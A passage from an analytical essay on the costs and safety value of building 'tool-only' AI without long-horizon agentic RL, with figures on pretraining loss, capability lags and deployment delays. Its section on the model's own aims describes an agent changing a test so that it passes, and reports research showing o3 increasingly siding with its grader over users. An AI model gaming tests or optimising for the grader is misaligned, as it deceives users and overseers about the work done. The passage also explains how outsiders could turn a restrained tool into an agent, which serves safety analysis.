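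A developer who stopped before RL would thus have given up 3.9 points, or about 8% of the final score, and would have needed about 12% more tool calls per question. This is a mild safety tax, slightly smaller than the 4.6 points gained from the additional training before fine-tuning. It could be larger with more RL, because scores kept improving throughout the run. But a customer who had to carry out each of the roughly 90 to 100 tool calls per question by hand would notice the deployment restraint far more than the missing RL.

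In a version that also works with images, RL raised the score on one benchmark from 20.2 to 26.6 but lowered it on another from 25.3 to 23.5. On average, RL still helped.

### Somebody has to produce the trajectories

Imitation looks cheap partly because someone has already paid to train the expert model. The 5,016 trajectories that turned Kimi-Dev into an agent came from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chu and colleagues used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce trajectories for their image version. Nanbeige LLM Lab ran several existing agent programs, including Claude Code, on the same software tasks and had open models carry out office work. The Alice AI Team included trajectories from its own RL runs in pretraining. Even the test of untouched base models began with three steps taken by a more thoroughly trained model.

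Developers rarely publish how they trained the models that serve as experts, but agentic RL is standard practice at the companies with the strongest agents. A tool-only developer who copies such an agent gets the results of RL without its cost. The low tax then depends on other developers not showing the same restraint.

A model trained by copying also tends to perform worse than the model it copies. In the same agent program, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 62.3% of the SWE-bench bugs and its imitator Kimi-Dev fixed 48.6%. By the time Yang and colleagues published, newer Claude models had passed 70%. If an agreement stopped agentic RL everywhere, new expert trajectories would become scarce, but better methods could learn more from the existing ones. On one tool-use benchmark, Chen and Yuille's method used a quarter of the expert data and matched an improved form of fine-tuning that used all of it.

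A developer could try to make its own. One method that the Alice AI Team uses starts from ordinary text that describes a procedure in several steps, and converts it into a session with tools. This needs a language model but no expert agent. Another is to let the tool itself attempt many tasks, keep the attempts that succeed and train on those. It looks like imitation, but it is very close to RL. In the simplest form of RL, the update to the model is

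$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

If the reward *R* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the failures drop out of the average, leaving the ordinary imitation update on the model's own successes. A developer who repeats this cycle of attempting, filtering and imitating is doing long-horizon agentic RL, whatever the method is called. Filtering also matters when the trajectories come from elsewhere. Chu and colleagues kept only those with a correct final answer, and Nanbeige LLM Lab kept only software fixes that passed the tests, so in both cases outcomes determined which behavior the student learned.

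People could be the experts instead. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* that people produce huge numbers of action records through everyday use of phones and computers. These records show what someone did but not why, and Ji and colleagues think a model that just imitates them will copy the surface pattern. They use the records as hints during RL. When every attempt at a task fails, they give the model the first few correct actions as a plan, and only as many as it needs to succeed.

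In tests on search tasks, this method worked about as well as imitation followed by RL. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 37% on the XBench benchmark with this method, compared with 18% with ordinary RL. The result weakens the idea that agents can only learn from other agents. But it doesn't give a tool-only developer a substitute, because the method still uses agentic RL. Without RL, that developer would have to add the missing reasoning to the records and hope that it resembles what the people were thinking.

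### Turning somebody else's tool into an agent

An outsider doesn't share these scruples and can use any available trajectories. If the tool is as well prepared as Kimi-Dev, training on about 100 trajectories brings it to the level that the raw base model reached with all 5,016. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a 72-billion-parameter model on 8 million tokens takes about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. A single high-end chip could do that in a few hours, though it would take several chips to hold the model.

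That requires access to the weights or to a service that fine-tunes the model on request. Someone who can only send text may not need either. Qin and colleagues got their base models to work as agents by changing the format of the text and running the commands that the models returned. A customer of a tool could write a short program that asks the tool for a command, runs it, and sends back the result with a request for the next one. The program would replace the person whom the developer intended to carry out the actions. Restraint in training does not prevent this. The developer would have to detect such programs from their pattern of requests, which may look much like a busy engineer's.

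Leaving out agentic RL therefore does little to stop somebody from using the model as an agent, though it does make the agent worse, by perhaps 8% in the search experiment. Keeping the weights private, controlling fine-tuning and monitoring how customers use the service would all give more protection, and a developer could do all three with a model that has had agentic RL.

The protection would be greater for tasks that agents can't learn well by imitation. An outsider who wanted an agent for projects lasting several weeks might find no trajectories to copy and would then have to run the expensive training. But the safety tax on the tool-only developer would also be high in that case.

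### The model's own aims

People who favor tool-only AI also worry about what the model itself tries to do. Outcome-based training makes whatever earned the reward more likely, including behavior nobody wanted. An agent fixing the leap-year bug, for example, could change the test instead of the date function. If the reward depended on that test, training would reinforce the whole session. A base model can already edit a test, so RL would add no ability here, but it would make the model more inclined to cheat.

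Even if agentic RL mostly elicits abilities a model already has, restraint isn't necessarily pointless, because RL may also change what the model tends to do with those abilities.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for one such change. They call a model a reward-seeker if it optimizes for what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever assigns the reward in training. Changing a reward-seeker's beliefs about the grader should therefore change its behavior.

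Changing only those beliefs isn't enough. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers list comprehensions to for-loops, two ways of writing the same repeated operation in a program. If it then writes more list comprehensions, it may be seeking reward, or it may have concluded that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on synthetic documents that state as fact that the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another, so the model has to side with one or the other.

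The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. Since each version took the same kind of test, this suggests that the additional RL caused the change.

This evidence comes from a single run, and safety training might reduce reward-seeking or merely hide it. It also raises a problem for the tool-only restraint, which leaves out long-horizon agentic RL but allows reasoning RL. OpenAI developed o3 as a reasoning model, so the restraint might not be enough to prevent reward-seeking.

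*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) raises the same difficulty. Its mathematical framework for how traits spread in training predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is such a strategy, because every environment has a reward.

A simplified calculation, not theirs, shows how this can happen. Suppose a model trains for 10,000 episodes. In each environment, a trick that works only there gets two units of reinforcement per episode, while a general habit of working out what the grader rewards gets one. With one environment, the trick gets 20,000 units and the habit gets 10,000. With ten environments of 1,000 episodes each, each trick gets only 2,000 units, while the habit still gets 10,000, five times as much, because it applies in all of them.

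Developers have good reasons to want varied training tasks. When the Alice AI Team generated database tasks for its agents, covering new subjects improved results more than adding similar tasks on old subjects. If RL follows the same pattern, the training that produces the most capable agents is also the most likely to produce reward-seekers.

This argument depends on how varied the training is, but the tool-only restraint limits how many steps each task has. A developer could run reasoning RL on mathematics, programming, law and medicine and still comply with the restraint, even though the training would be very varied. Training an agent only to fix bugs in one programming language would violate the restraint, despite being much less varied. To reduce reward-seeking, limiting the amount and breadth of outcome-based training might work better than singling out long tasks.

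Long tasks probably add to the danger. An agent that can edit files, run programs and send messages has more ways to obtain a reward improperly than a model that writes one answer. When the only reward comes at the end, an improper step gets as much credit as the other steps. An agent whose goal is to satisfy its grader also has more opportunity to act on that goal in a week of unsupervised work than in a short task. But these are arguments from how the training works, and Højmark and colleagues' result doesn't separate long tasks from short ones.

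It is also unclear what a student model learns from imitating an agent. If a reward-seeking agent writes the trajectories, the student may learn its habits, particularly where they led to outcomes that passed the filter. Or it may learn only the visible skill, because most successful sessions look the same whatever the agent's motive. Researchers could help settle this by applying the contrastive test to a model before and after it imitates an agent, and comparing the change with that from an equal amount of RL.

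### Tax and protection on each rung

The ladder of restraint looks different when we consider what each rung still protects against. The table's conversion column assumes that an outsider has the weights.

| Highest rung the developer uses | What it loses as an agent | What an outsider needs to make an agent | What restraint may still avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 31% to 49% of the finished model's score on software bugs | A suitable text format and a few example steps | Any reward for the model's own attempts |
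| Supervised fine-tuning | Depends mostly on the passive training before it | Perhaps 100 to 200 trajectories if the model is well prepared | The same, unless an RL-trained model wrote the examples |
| Reasoning RL | A lot, if no agents' records were in its training data | Roughly 100 trajectories after practice on the same kind of task | Reward for long sessions of action, but perhaps not reward-seeking |
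| Imitation of agents' trajectories | About 8% of the score in the search experiment | Nothing more | Reward for the model's own long sessions, though it may copy habits from agents that had it |
| Long-horizon agentic RL | Nothing | Nothing more | Nothing |

Developers give up the least ability if they train a model by imitation and skip agentic RL. They lose little, at least on tasks where good trajectories exist, but they have still built an agent and have only avoided one way of improving it. Whether this makes the model safer depends largely on whether student models inherit their teachers' aims, which is still unknown. A developer who wanted to be more certain could replace trajectories from RL-trained agents with converted text or people's work. The model would probably be less capable, but there would be better reason to expect its motives to differ from those of RL-trained agents.

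Judging by o3, the step from fine-tuning to reasoning RL may matter more for reward-seeking. But going by Epoch AI's estimates of the gains from reasoning training, giving up that step would also sacrifice much more capability.

The case for restraint also depends on who will hold the model. If a developer publishes the weights, other people can add agentic training, so the developer's own restraint offers very little protection. If it keeps the weights and the model will do important work inside the company, the ease with which outsiders could add that training matters less, and the model's aims matter more. In that case, giving up a few points of ability could be worthwhile even if the base model already had all of an agent's skills.

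## How far behind would a tool-only developer be, on the laboratories' own figures?

None of these experiments measures the safety tax in months or years, but a rough estimate became possible in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of their main models. Loss describes only the base model, so if two models have the same loss and one is much more capable, the difference comes from what happened after pretraining, much of which is RL.

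Some of the measured gap comes from reasoning RL, which a tool-only developer can also use, so the comparison overstates how far behind that developer would be. But the comparison does use frontier models, unlike the experiments.

### The two sets of figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do this for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

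$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of its own code that the models did not train on. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%. OpenAI reached a loss of 0.76 in 2026, which corresponds to a probability of 47%.

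Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's losses, which fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. These are far lower than OpenAI's, but each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). Anthropic also splits text into many more tokens per word, according to Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). If one company splits the same file into 25% more tokens and predicts the whole file equally well, its loss per token is a fifth lower.

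Kaplan set the losses beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable, because Anthropic added its own benchmarks to Epoch's method and too few benchmarks link the two sets, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the research group. Fable 5.2, for example, scores 179.4 on AECI (Lifland 2026, *Seth Lifland's Shortform*) and 174 on Epoch's index. Converting a gap in AECI points into time therefore requires a yearly rate of progress measured in AECI points.

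Comparisons between the companies are also biased towards Claude. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public ones, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report that details Kaplan's figures. Comparisons within one company avoid this problem.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

These are the models that matter most here, with the figures that 凤凰网 gives:

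| Model | Pretraining loss (own company's test) | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores 12 points lower than o3. Kaplan uses these cases to argue that loss doesn't measure what large-scale RL contributes.

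The Claude models released between June 2024 and February 2025 show the same pattern more gradually. Their score rose 10.5 points in those eight months without any visible change in loss. Anthropic's leading models gained about 13.6 AECI points a year on average up to Claude Opus 4.6, or about 9 points in eight months. The company therefore slightly exceeded its average pace with no measurable improvement in pretraining.

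The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 reflect the combined effects of three changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that, within a few months, developers scaled up RL, had models write out their reasoning, and spent more compute on each answer. These effects are hard to separate, because RL also taught the models to make good use of the longer reasoning.

### From points to months

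To turn the gap into a lag, suppose first that the restrained developer and the frontier improve at the same pace. At about 14 AECI points a year, a gap of 22 points is

$$\frac{22}{14}\approx 1.6\ \text{years},$$

or 19 months.

Progress has sped up since then. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Anthropic's models, and *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the new trend at 29 points a year. At that pace, 22 points take only nine months to gain. Faster progress shortens the lag in months but doesn't narrow the capability gap between the restrained model and its rival.

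A developer without RL may not keep the same pace, however, because it can improve its models only through pretraining. GPT-4.5 gives a rough estimate of the gain from better pretraining. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score was 10 points higher, so each point took a 0.0028 reduction in loss. At that rate, matching o3's 22-point gain would take a reduction of about 0.062.

How long that takes depends on how fast loss falls. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fit two straight lines to the losses of the 13 released OpenAI models. The lines meet in February 2026, with loss falling by 0.022 per year before then and by 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out OpenAI's newest internal model.

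| Pace of pretraining | Fall in loss per year | Implied AECI points per year | Time to make up 22 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 8 | 2.8 years |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 56 | 5 months |

A developer without this RL would thus be about three years or about five months behind, depending on which line applies. Both estimates depend on a single comparison, between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and neither line describes well what such a developer could do.

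### The old pace is probably too slow

Most of the fall in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5, at 0.99, and GPT-4, at 0.91. The loss fell by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, which came two years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little change even up to GPT-5.2 and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. He makes an exception for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

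But OpenAI wasn't trying very hard to lower its loss in those years, or at least it rarely trained a new base model from scratch. After GPT-4.5, it went more than a year without a completely new one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. Adding RL to its existing base models was a cheaper way to improve its products. A developer without that option would have put more people and chips into pretraining, and its loss would probably have fallen faster.

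The measurement may also hide some early progress. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart does not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer makes fewer and longer tokens, each is harder to predict, and GPT-4o's loss looks too high compared with GPT-4's. This doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, but it affects the slope before 2026. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the whole curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small.

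One piece of evidence supports the old pace of about 8 index points a year from pretraining alone. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's own index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The later pace was about 15 points a year, so the earlier one was about 8. That was before large-scale reasoning RL, so most of those points should have come from pretraining. The two indexes differ, and the match could be luck.

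### The new pace is probably too fast

At GPT-4.5's rate and the 2026 pace, pretraining alone would add 56 AECI points a year, nearly twice what Anthropic achieves with all its methods. A second check gives even more reason to doubt the estimate. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, 0.143 lower than GPT-4o's. If each 0.0028 of loss were worth a point, GPT-4o with Astra's base model would score about 178. Astra scores 176.4 with all its RL, so the calculation, taken literally, would mean that two years of additional RL had made the model slightly worse.

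So a given fall in loss raised the score by fewer points in 2026 than it did with GPT-4.5. Comparing o3 with Astra gives a more careful rate, because both had extensive RL. Loss fell by 0.141 between them and the score rose by 27.4 points. If better pretraining caused the whole rise, each point took a fall in loss of about 0.0051, and making up 22 points would take a fall of 0.113, or nine months at the 2026 pace. If pretraining caused half the rise and more RL caused the other half, it would take 17 months. The first assumption overstates pretraining's contribution, because OpenAI surely improved its RL over the same period.

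METR noticed the same mismatch. Loss broke its trend in 2026, but Epoch's index and METR's own index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR that might explain this, which METR has reviewed less than its usual research. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Loss doesn't measure that skill, because the model only has to predict the next token of an existing text.

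This would put a tool-only developer at a disadvantage. Much of what RL teaches a model is how to use a large number of tokens well, by trying something, noticing the error and trying again. A tool-only developer could match a rival's loss and still get less out of each additional hour the model works.

### Did agents help to produce the new pace?

The faster fall in loss came when AI agents were already doing much of the work at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. If agents found the improvements in pretraining, a developer who refuses to build agents can't assume its own loss would fall at the 2026 pace.

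Anthropic's figures on merged code are unfavorable to tools in particular, because they suggest that chatbots without agents made little difference to how much code engineers produced. The amount merged per engineer stayed constant from 2021 through 2024, although from 2023 chatbots were writing short passages for engineers to copy. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Newer models were also better in every respect, so the switch to agents doesn't account for the whole increase.

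Writing more code doesn't necessarily improve pretraining. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation of the jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from the models of the time. METR thinks AI probably drove much of the faster progress on AECI since October 2025, but it has no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning.

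The estimate depends heavily on how much of the acceleration is due to agents. If none of it is, which is the generous assumption above, the restrained developer takes nine months to make up the 22 points. If half of it is, loss would fall 2.7 times as fast without agents as it did before 2026, rather than 7.1 times, and the developer would need 23 months. If all of it is, loss would fall at the pre-2026 rate and the developer would need about five years.

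A tool-only developer could still rent a rival's agents to do its engineering, and its pretraining text could include records of their work. Both would become scarcer if everyone stopped building agents.

### The compute behind these models

GPT-4.5 also allows an estimate of the compute multiplier. By Ord's account, it was OpenAI's attempt at a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and it gained 10 points over GPT-4o. If every further tenfold increase did the same, 22 points would take

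$$10^{22/10}\approx 160$$

times as much compute. For o1, which is 15.5 points ahead of GPT-4o, the multiplier is about 35. Epoch AI's separate estimate for o1 had a central value of 10 and a range from 1 to 100, so the two are compatible, if not very close.

Compute alone would not close the gap. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains, so total training compute is now a far less informative measure of a model than its loss. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run.

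Most of the Claude models released in 2026 already stayed below that limit, with RL included. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says that some of these models advanced the frontier and that many used much less than the limit.

This limits how much compute agentic RL can have used in those runs. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token. Generating a token and then training on it takes roughly eight operations per parameter, so an attempt of a million tokens takes about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, ignoring the extra compute for long contexts. Half of a budget of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be enough for about 14 million such attempts. Each attempt provides at most one bit, so together they would provide no more information than a few dozen books.

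McCandlish's statement does not specify whether the share was a tenth, a half or nine tenths. It covers most models but not all, and Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models may well have used more. It also excludes experiments before the final run, so a developer who gave up agentic RL would save more than the final runs suggest. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL need so much of it.

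### How much of the gap belongs to agentic RL?

GPT-4o is a reasonable stand-in for a model trained with fine-tuning and RL from human feedback but little else. A tool-only developer could go well beyond it, because most of the improvement in o1 and o3 came from reasoning RL, which the tool-only restraint allows. The 22 points are therefore mostly the tax on a stricter policy that also rules out reasoning RL.

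The published figures don't show how much of such a gap long-horizon agentic RL accounts for. The table works out the lag for several possible shares, along with the compute multiplier at 10 points per tenfold increase:

| Agentic RL's share of the 22 points | Points lost | Lag at 14 points a year | Lag at 29 points a year | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22 | 19 months | 9 months | 160 |
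| Half | 11 | 9 months | 5 months | 13 |
| A quarter | 5.5 | 5 months | 2 months | 3.5 |
| A tenth | 2.2 | 2 months | 1 month | 1.7 |

The lower rows are more plausible for o3-generation models. That may no longer hold, because developers have since moved much more of their training to long tasks, and the total gain from RL may now be well above 22 points.

The Claude comparison may instead understate the value of RL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software for its time. According to a comment in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, this led people to suspect that some RL was involved. If so, 3.5 Sonnet's score already includes some of the benefit of RL, and the 10.5-point gain from there to 3.7 Sonnet leaves that part out.

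Anthropic's history may nevertheless show how adopting a method late affects a laboratory. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reasoning RL caused both changes and reached Anthropic later. A laboratory that stayed at 8 points a year while its rivals moved at 15 would fall 7 points further behind every year. In practice Anthropic stayed close, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 2 points below o1, which had come out a few months earlier. But Anthropic was still using RL, and a company that abstained from it would have had a harder time keeping up.

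### Long tasks

An index that averages over many benchmarks can hide a large deficit on long tasks. METR measures performance on long tasks directly, by the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. This was about an hour and a half for o3. Anthropic gives the same figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although that model scores 8.5 points lower on AECI. If METR's tests of the two models are comparable, they performed equally well on long software tasks despite a seven-month gap on the index.

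Task length also shows more clearly what a lag means to a customer. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, 3.7 Sonnet an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 12 hours a year after that, with a doubling time of roughly four months. On that trend, when the frontier handles 12-hour tasks, the model of a developer 19 months behind would handle tasks of about 27 minutes. On the older trend in *METR Time Horizons*, which doubles every seven months, it would handle tasks of nearly two hours. Both estimates assume that the lag on long tasks is no worse than the lag on the index, but it may be greater because agentic RL specifically targets long tasks.

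On other kinds of work, a tool-only developer might hardly be behind at all. Epoch AI looked for the acceleration of 2024 in four measures and found it in three. The exception was based on WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't concentrated on work of that kind.

### Does pretraining create what RL uses?

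Pachocki would give the base model more weight than these scores suggest. He thinks the techniques that developers apply to it are "mostly harnessing" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He also thinks new and surprising abilities appear mainly when prediction improves, and says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model use it.

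If Pachocki is right, a tool-only developer who kept up in pretraining would have the important abilities on time and would need only a substitute for the harness. GPT-4.5 counts against the strongest version of this view, because it had a better base model than o3 and still fell well short of it. Pachocki could answer that an index mostly measures how well the harness works. The mathematics doesn't settle the question either, because the model with a loss of 0.76 appears to be Astra or a close relative, and OpenAI trains such models with a lot of RL.

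The newest Claude models fit his view better than the older ones did. These are the figures from 凤凰网 for the second half of 2026 and the month before it:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
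| Unreleased model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Across the six models, the correlation between loss and score is −0.95. But both were improving month by month, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

Models from about the same time are more informative. In August, the unreleased model's loss was 0.010 below Fable 5.1's, a larger gap than the one between Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, but it scored only 1.2 points higher. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, released two months earlier, with almost the same loss. The frontier advances 29 points a year, or about 4.8 in two months, so nearly all of its advance between those two releases could have come from training after pretraining. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, but the figures don't show how many involve long tasks.

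Pachocki and Kaplan can both be right if RL adds more to a better base model, as it did in the chess experiments. In that case, a tool-only developer could match its rival's loss and still fall behind.

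## Can a tool-only developer stay competitive?

A tool-only developer faces two disadvantages, a training tax and a deployment tax. The training tax is the ability its model lacks because it had no long-horizon agentic RL, which puts the model between one and nineteen months behind, according to the laboratories' own figures. The deployment tax is the time people spend carrying out the actions themselves, which customers lose even if the model is as good as any rival's.

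### What it costs to keep people in the loop

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern illustrates the deployment tax with high-frequency trading. If a person who oversees a trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, the process can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, however fast the program becomes. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up one part of a process. If people take a share *h* of the original time and the rest becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

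$$S=\frac{1}{h+\frac{1-h}{k}},$$

which can never exceed 1/*h*.

An agent that also takes over the people's part, and does it *k* times faster, speeds up the whole process *k* times. Customers of the tool therefore take longer than customers of the agent by a factor of

$$\frac{k}{S}=hk+(1-h).$$

| People's share of the original time | Speed-up with a tool, *k* = 10 | Speed-up with a tool, *k* = 100 | Deployment tax, *k* = 10 | Deployment tax, *k* = 100 |
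|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5.5 times as long | 50.5 times as long |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

So the deployment tax gets worse as models get faster, and closing the gap in ability does nothing to reduce it.

The developer has some control over *h*. The search agent described earlier needed about 90 tool calls per question, and a person who spent 20 seconds on each would need half an hour. Reading and applying a finished patch for the leap-year bug might take five minutes. A tool that prepares a complete piece of work for one approval therefore takes much less of a person's time than one that needs help at every step. But it also receives fewer results along the way, so it has fewer chances to detect and correct its mistakes.

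People can also improve the result. In advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters contributed a great deal by choosing among several programs' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the person on the other team made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as a wrong mouse click. The deployment tax was negative as long as people's judgment helped more than their mistakes hurt, and it turned positive when the programs improved. People who rarely find an error may also stop looking, in which case customers wait longer and get little protection.

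### Gwern's argument, step by step

Gwern expects agents to beat tools for three reasons.

Customers want a job done, and advice is only a substitute. Gwern points out that nobody wants directions from Google Maps for their own sake, and that people would rather reach their destination without having to drive. He therefore expects customers to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse.

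In software, this has largely come true. In an interview, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, was doubling every month. He adds that the figures may overstate the growth, because they leave out ChatGPT, which the researchers may already have been using. As noted earlier, Anthropic's engineers merged no more code with chatbots than without them, but much more once Claude could run code itself. However, software suits agents unusually well, because tests are quick and mistakes are usually easy to undo.

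Gwern then gives a short proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can choose to only answer questions, and that it does better where acting helps. He assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and operates long enough to make up for what it loses by exploring.

The proof compares what the two kinds of system could do in principle, but a developer has a limited budget, and agentic RL takes compute away from passive training. The spending patterns and experiments described earlier suggest that the trade is usually worth making, so this objection is fairly weak. A more serious objection is that the model itself makes the choice not to act. A customer who uses an agent-trained model purely as an adviser still depends on its advice, and training may have changed what the model aims for when advising. o3 sided more with its grader as RL went on. Anthropic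 says there is evidence that flawed RL environments contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). An agent may therefore have all of a tool's abilities but be less trustworthy.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* treats every choice a system makes about its own data and computation as an action. A network with attention chooses which parts of its input to focus on, and adaptive computation lets it spend longer on hard inputs. In active learning, the system selects the examples it would learn the most from. On one toy problem, this reduces the number of examples needed to reach an error rate ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly 10 examples instead of 1,000. Systems can also help design their own networks and learn by acting on the world. AlphaGo reached professional level by imitating human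 moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

Most of these advantages turned out to be available without agents. Today's language models are built around attention, and passive training is enough to teach them to use it. Reasoning RL teaches a model when to think for longer. Researchers can find better data and network designs through ordinary experiments. A tool-only developer mainly lacks the outermost level, where the system acts and learns from the results.

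Gwern's case is stronger there. He argues that human experts avoid the most catastrophic mistakes, so records of their work leave large gaps in what a model can learn. This fits the finding that agentic RL mainly improved how agents recovered after going wrong. He concedes that such training is harder to build and can take much more compute, but expects its advantage to grow as hardware improves and tasks get harder.

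### A country of tools and a country of agents

Companies and countries may face different trade-offs. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organization RAND, estimates what a whole economy would lose by using AI only as a tool. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers more productive but never works on its own. In Agent World, agents can replace workers and researchers, and more computers mean more agents. Output in the two worlds is

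$$Y_{\text{tool}}=K^{\alpha}(AH)^{1-\alpha},\qquad Y_{\text{agent}}=K^{\alpha}\big[A(H+\omega N)\big]^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here *K* is capital, *A* the level of technology, *H* the number of human workers, *N* the number of agents, and ω the number of people whose work one agent can do. The exponent α is capital's share of output, set at 0.35.

Sytsma simulated Agent World and Tool World 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045, varying the unknown quantities. Agent World grew faster by 3.8 percentage points a year on average and by 2.6 points in the median run. Its economy in 2045 was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few extreme runs raise that average. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, it would be only about 1.7 times as large. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 points a year, when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

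The model's assumptions account for much of this result. Tool World is limited by its human population, which grows by less than 1% a year, while Agent World ends many runs with millions or even billions of AI workers. Sytsma therefore calls Agent World's faster growth unsurprising. Each agent is also as productive as one to ten people, whereas a tool raises a researcher's output by only 10% to 90%. A general-purpose tool that made researchers ten times as productive would still be tool-only AI, but it falls outside the model's range. The 3.8 points are therefore weak evidence of how much agentic RL adds to an otherwise similar AI model.

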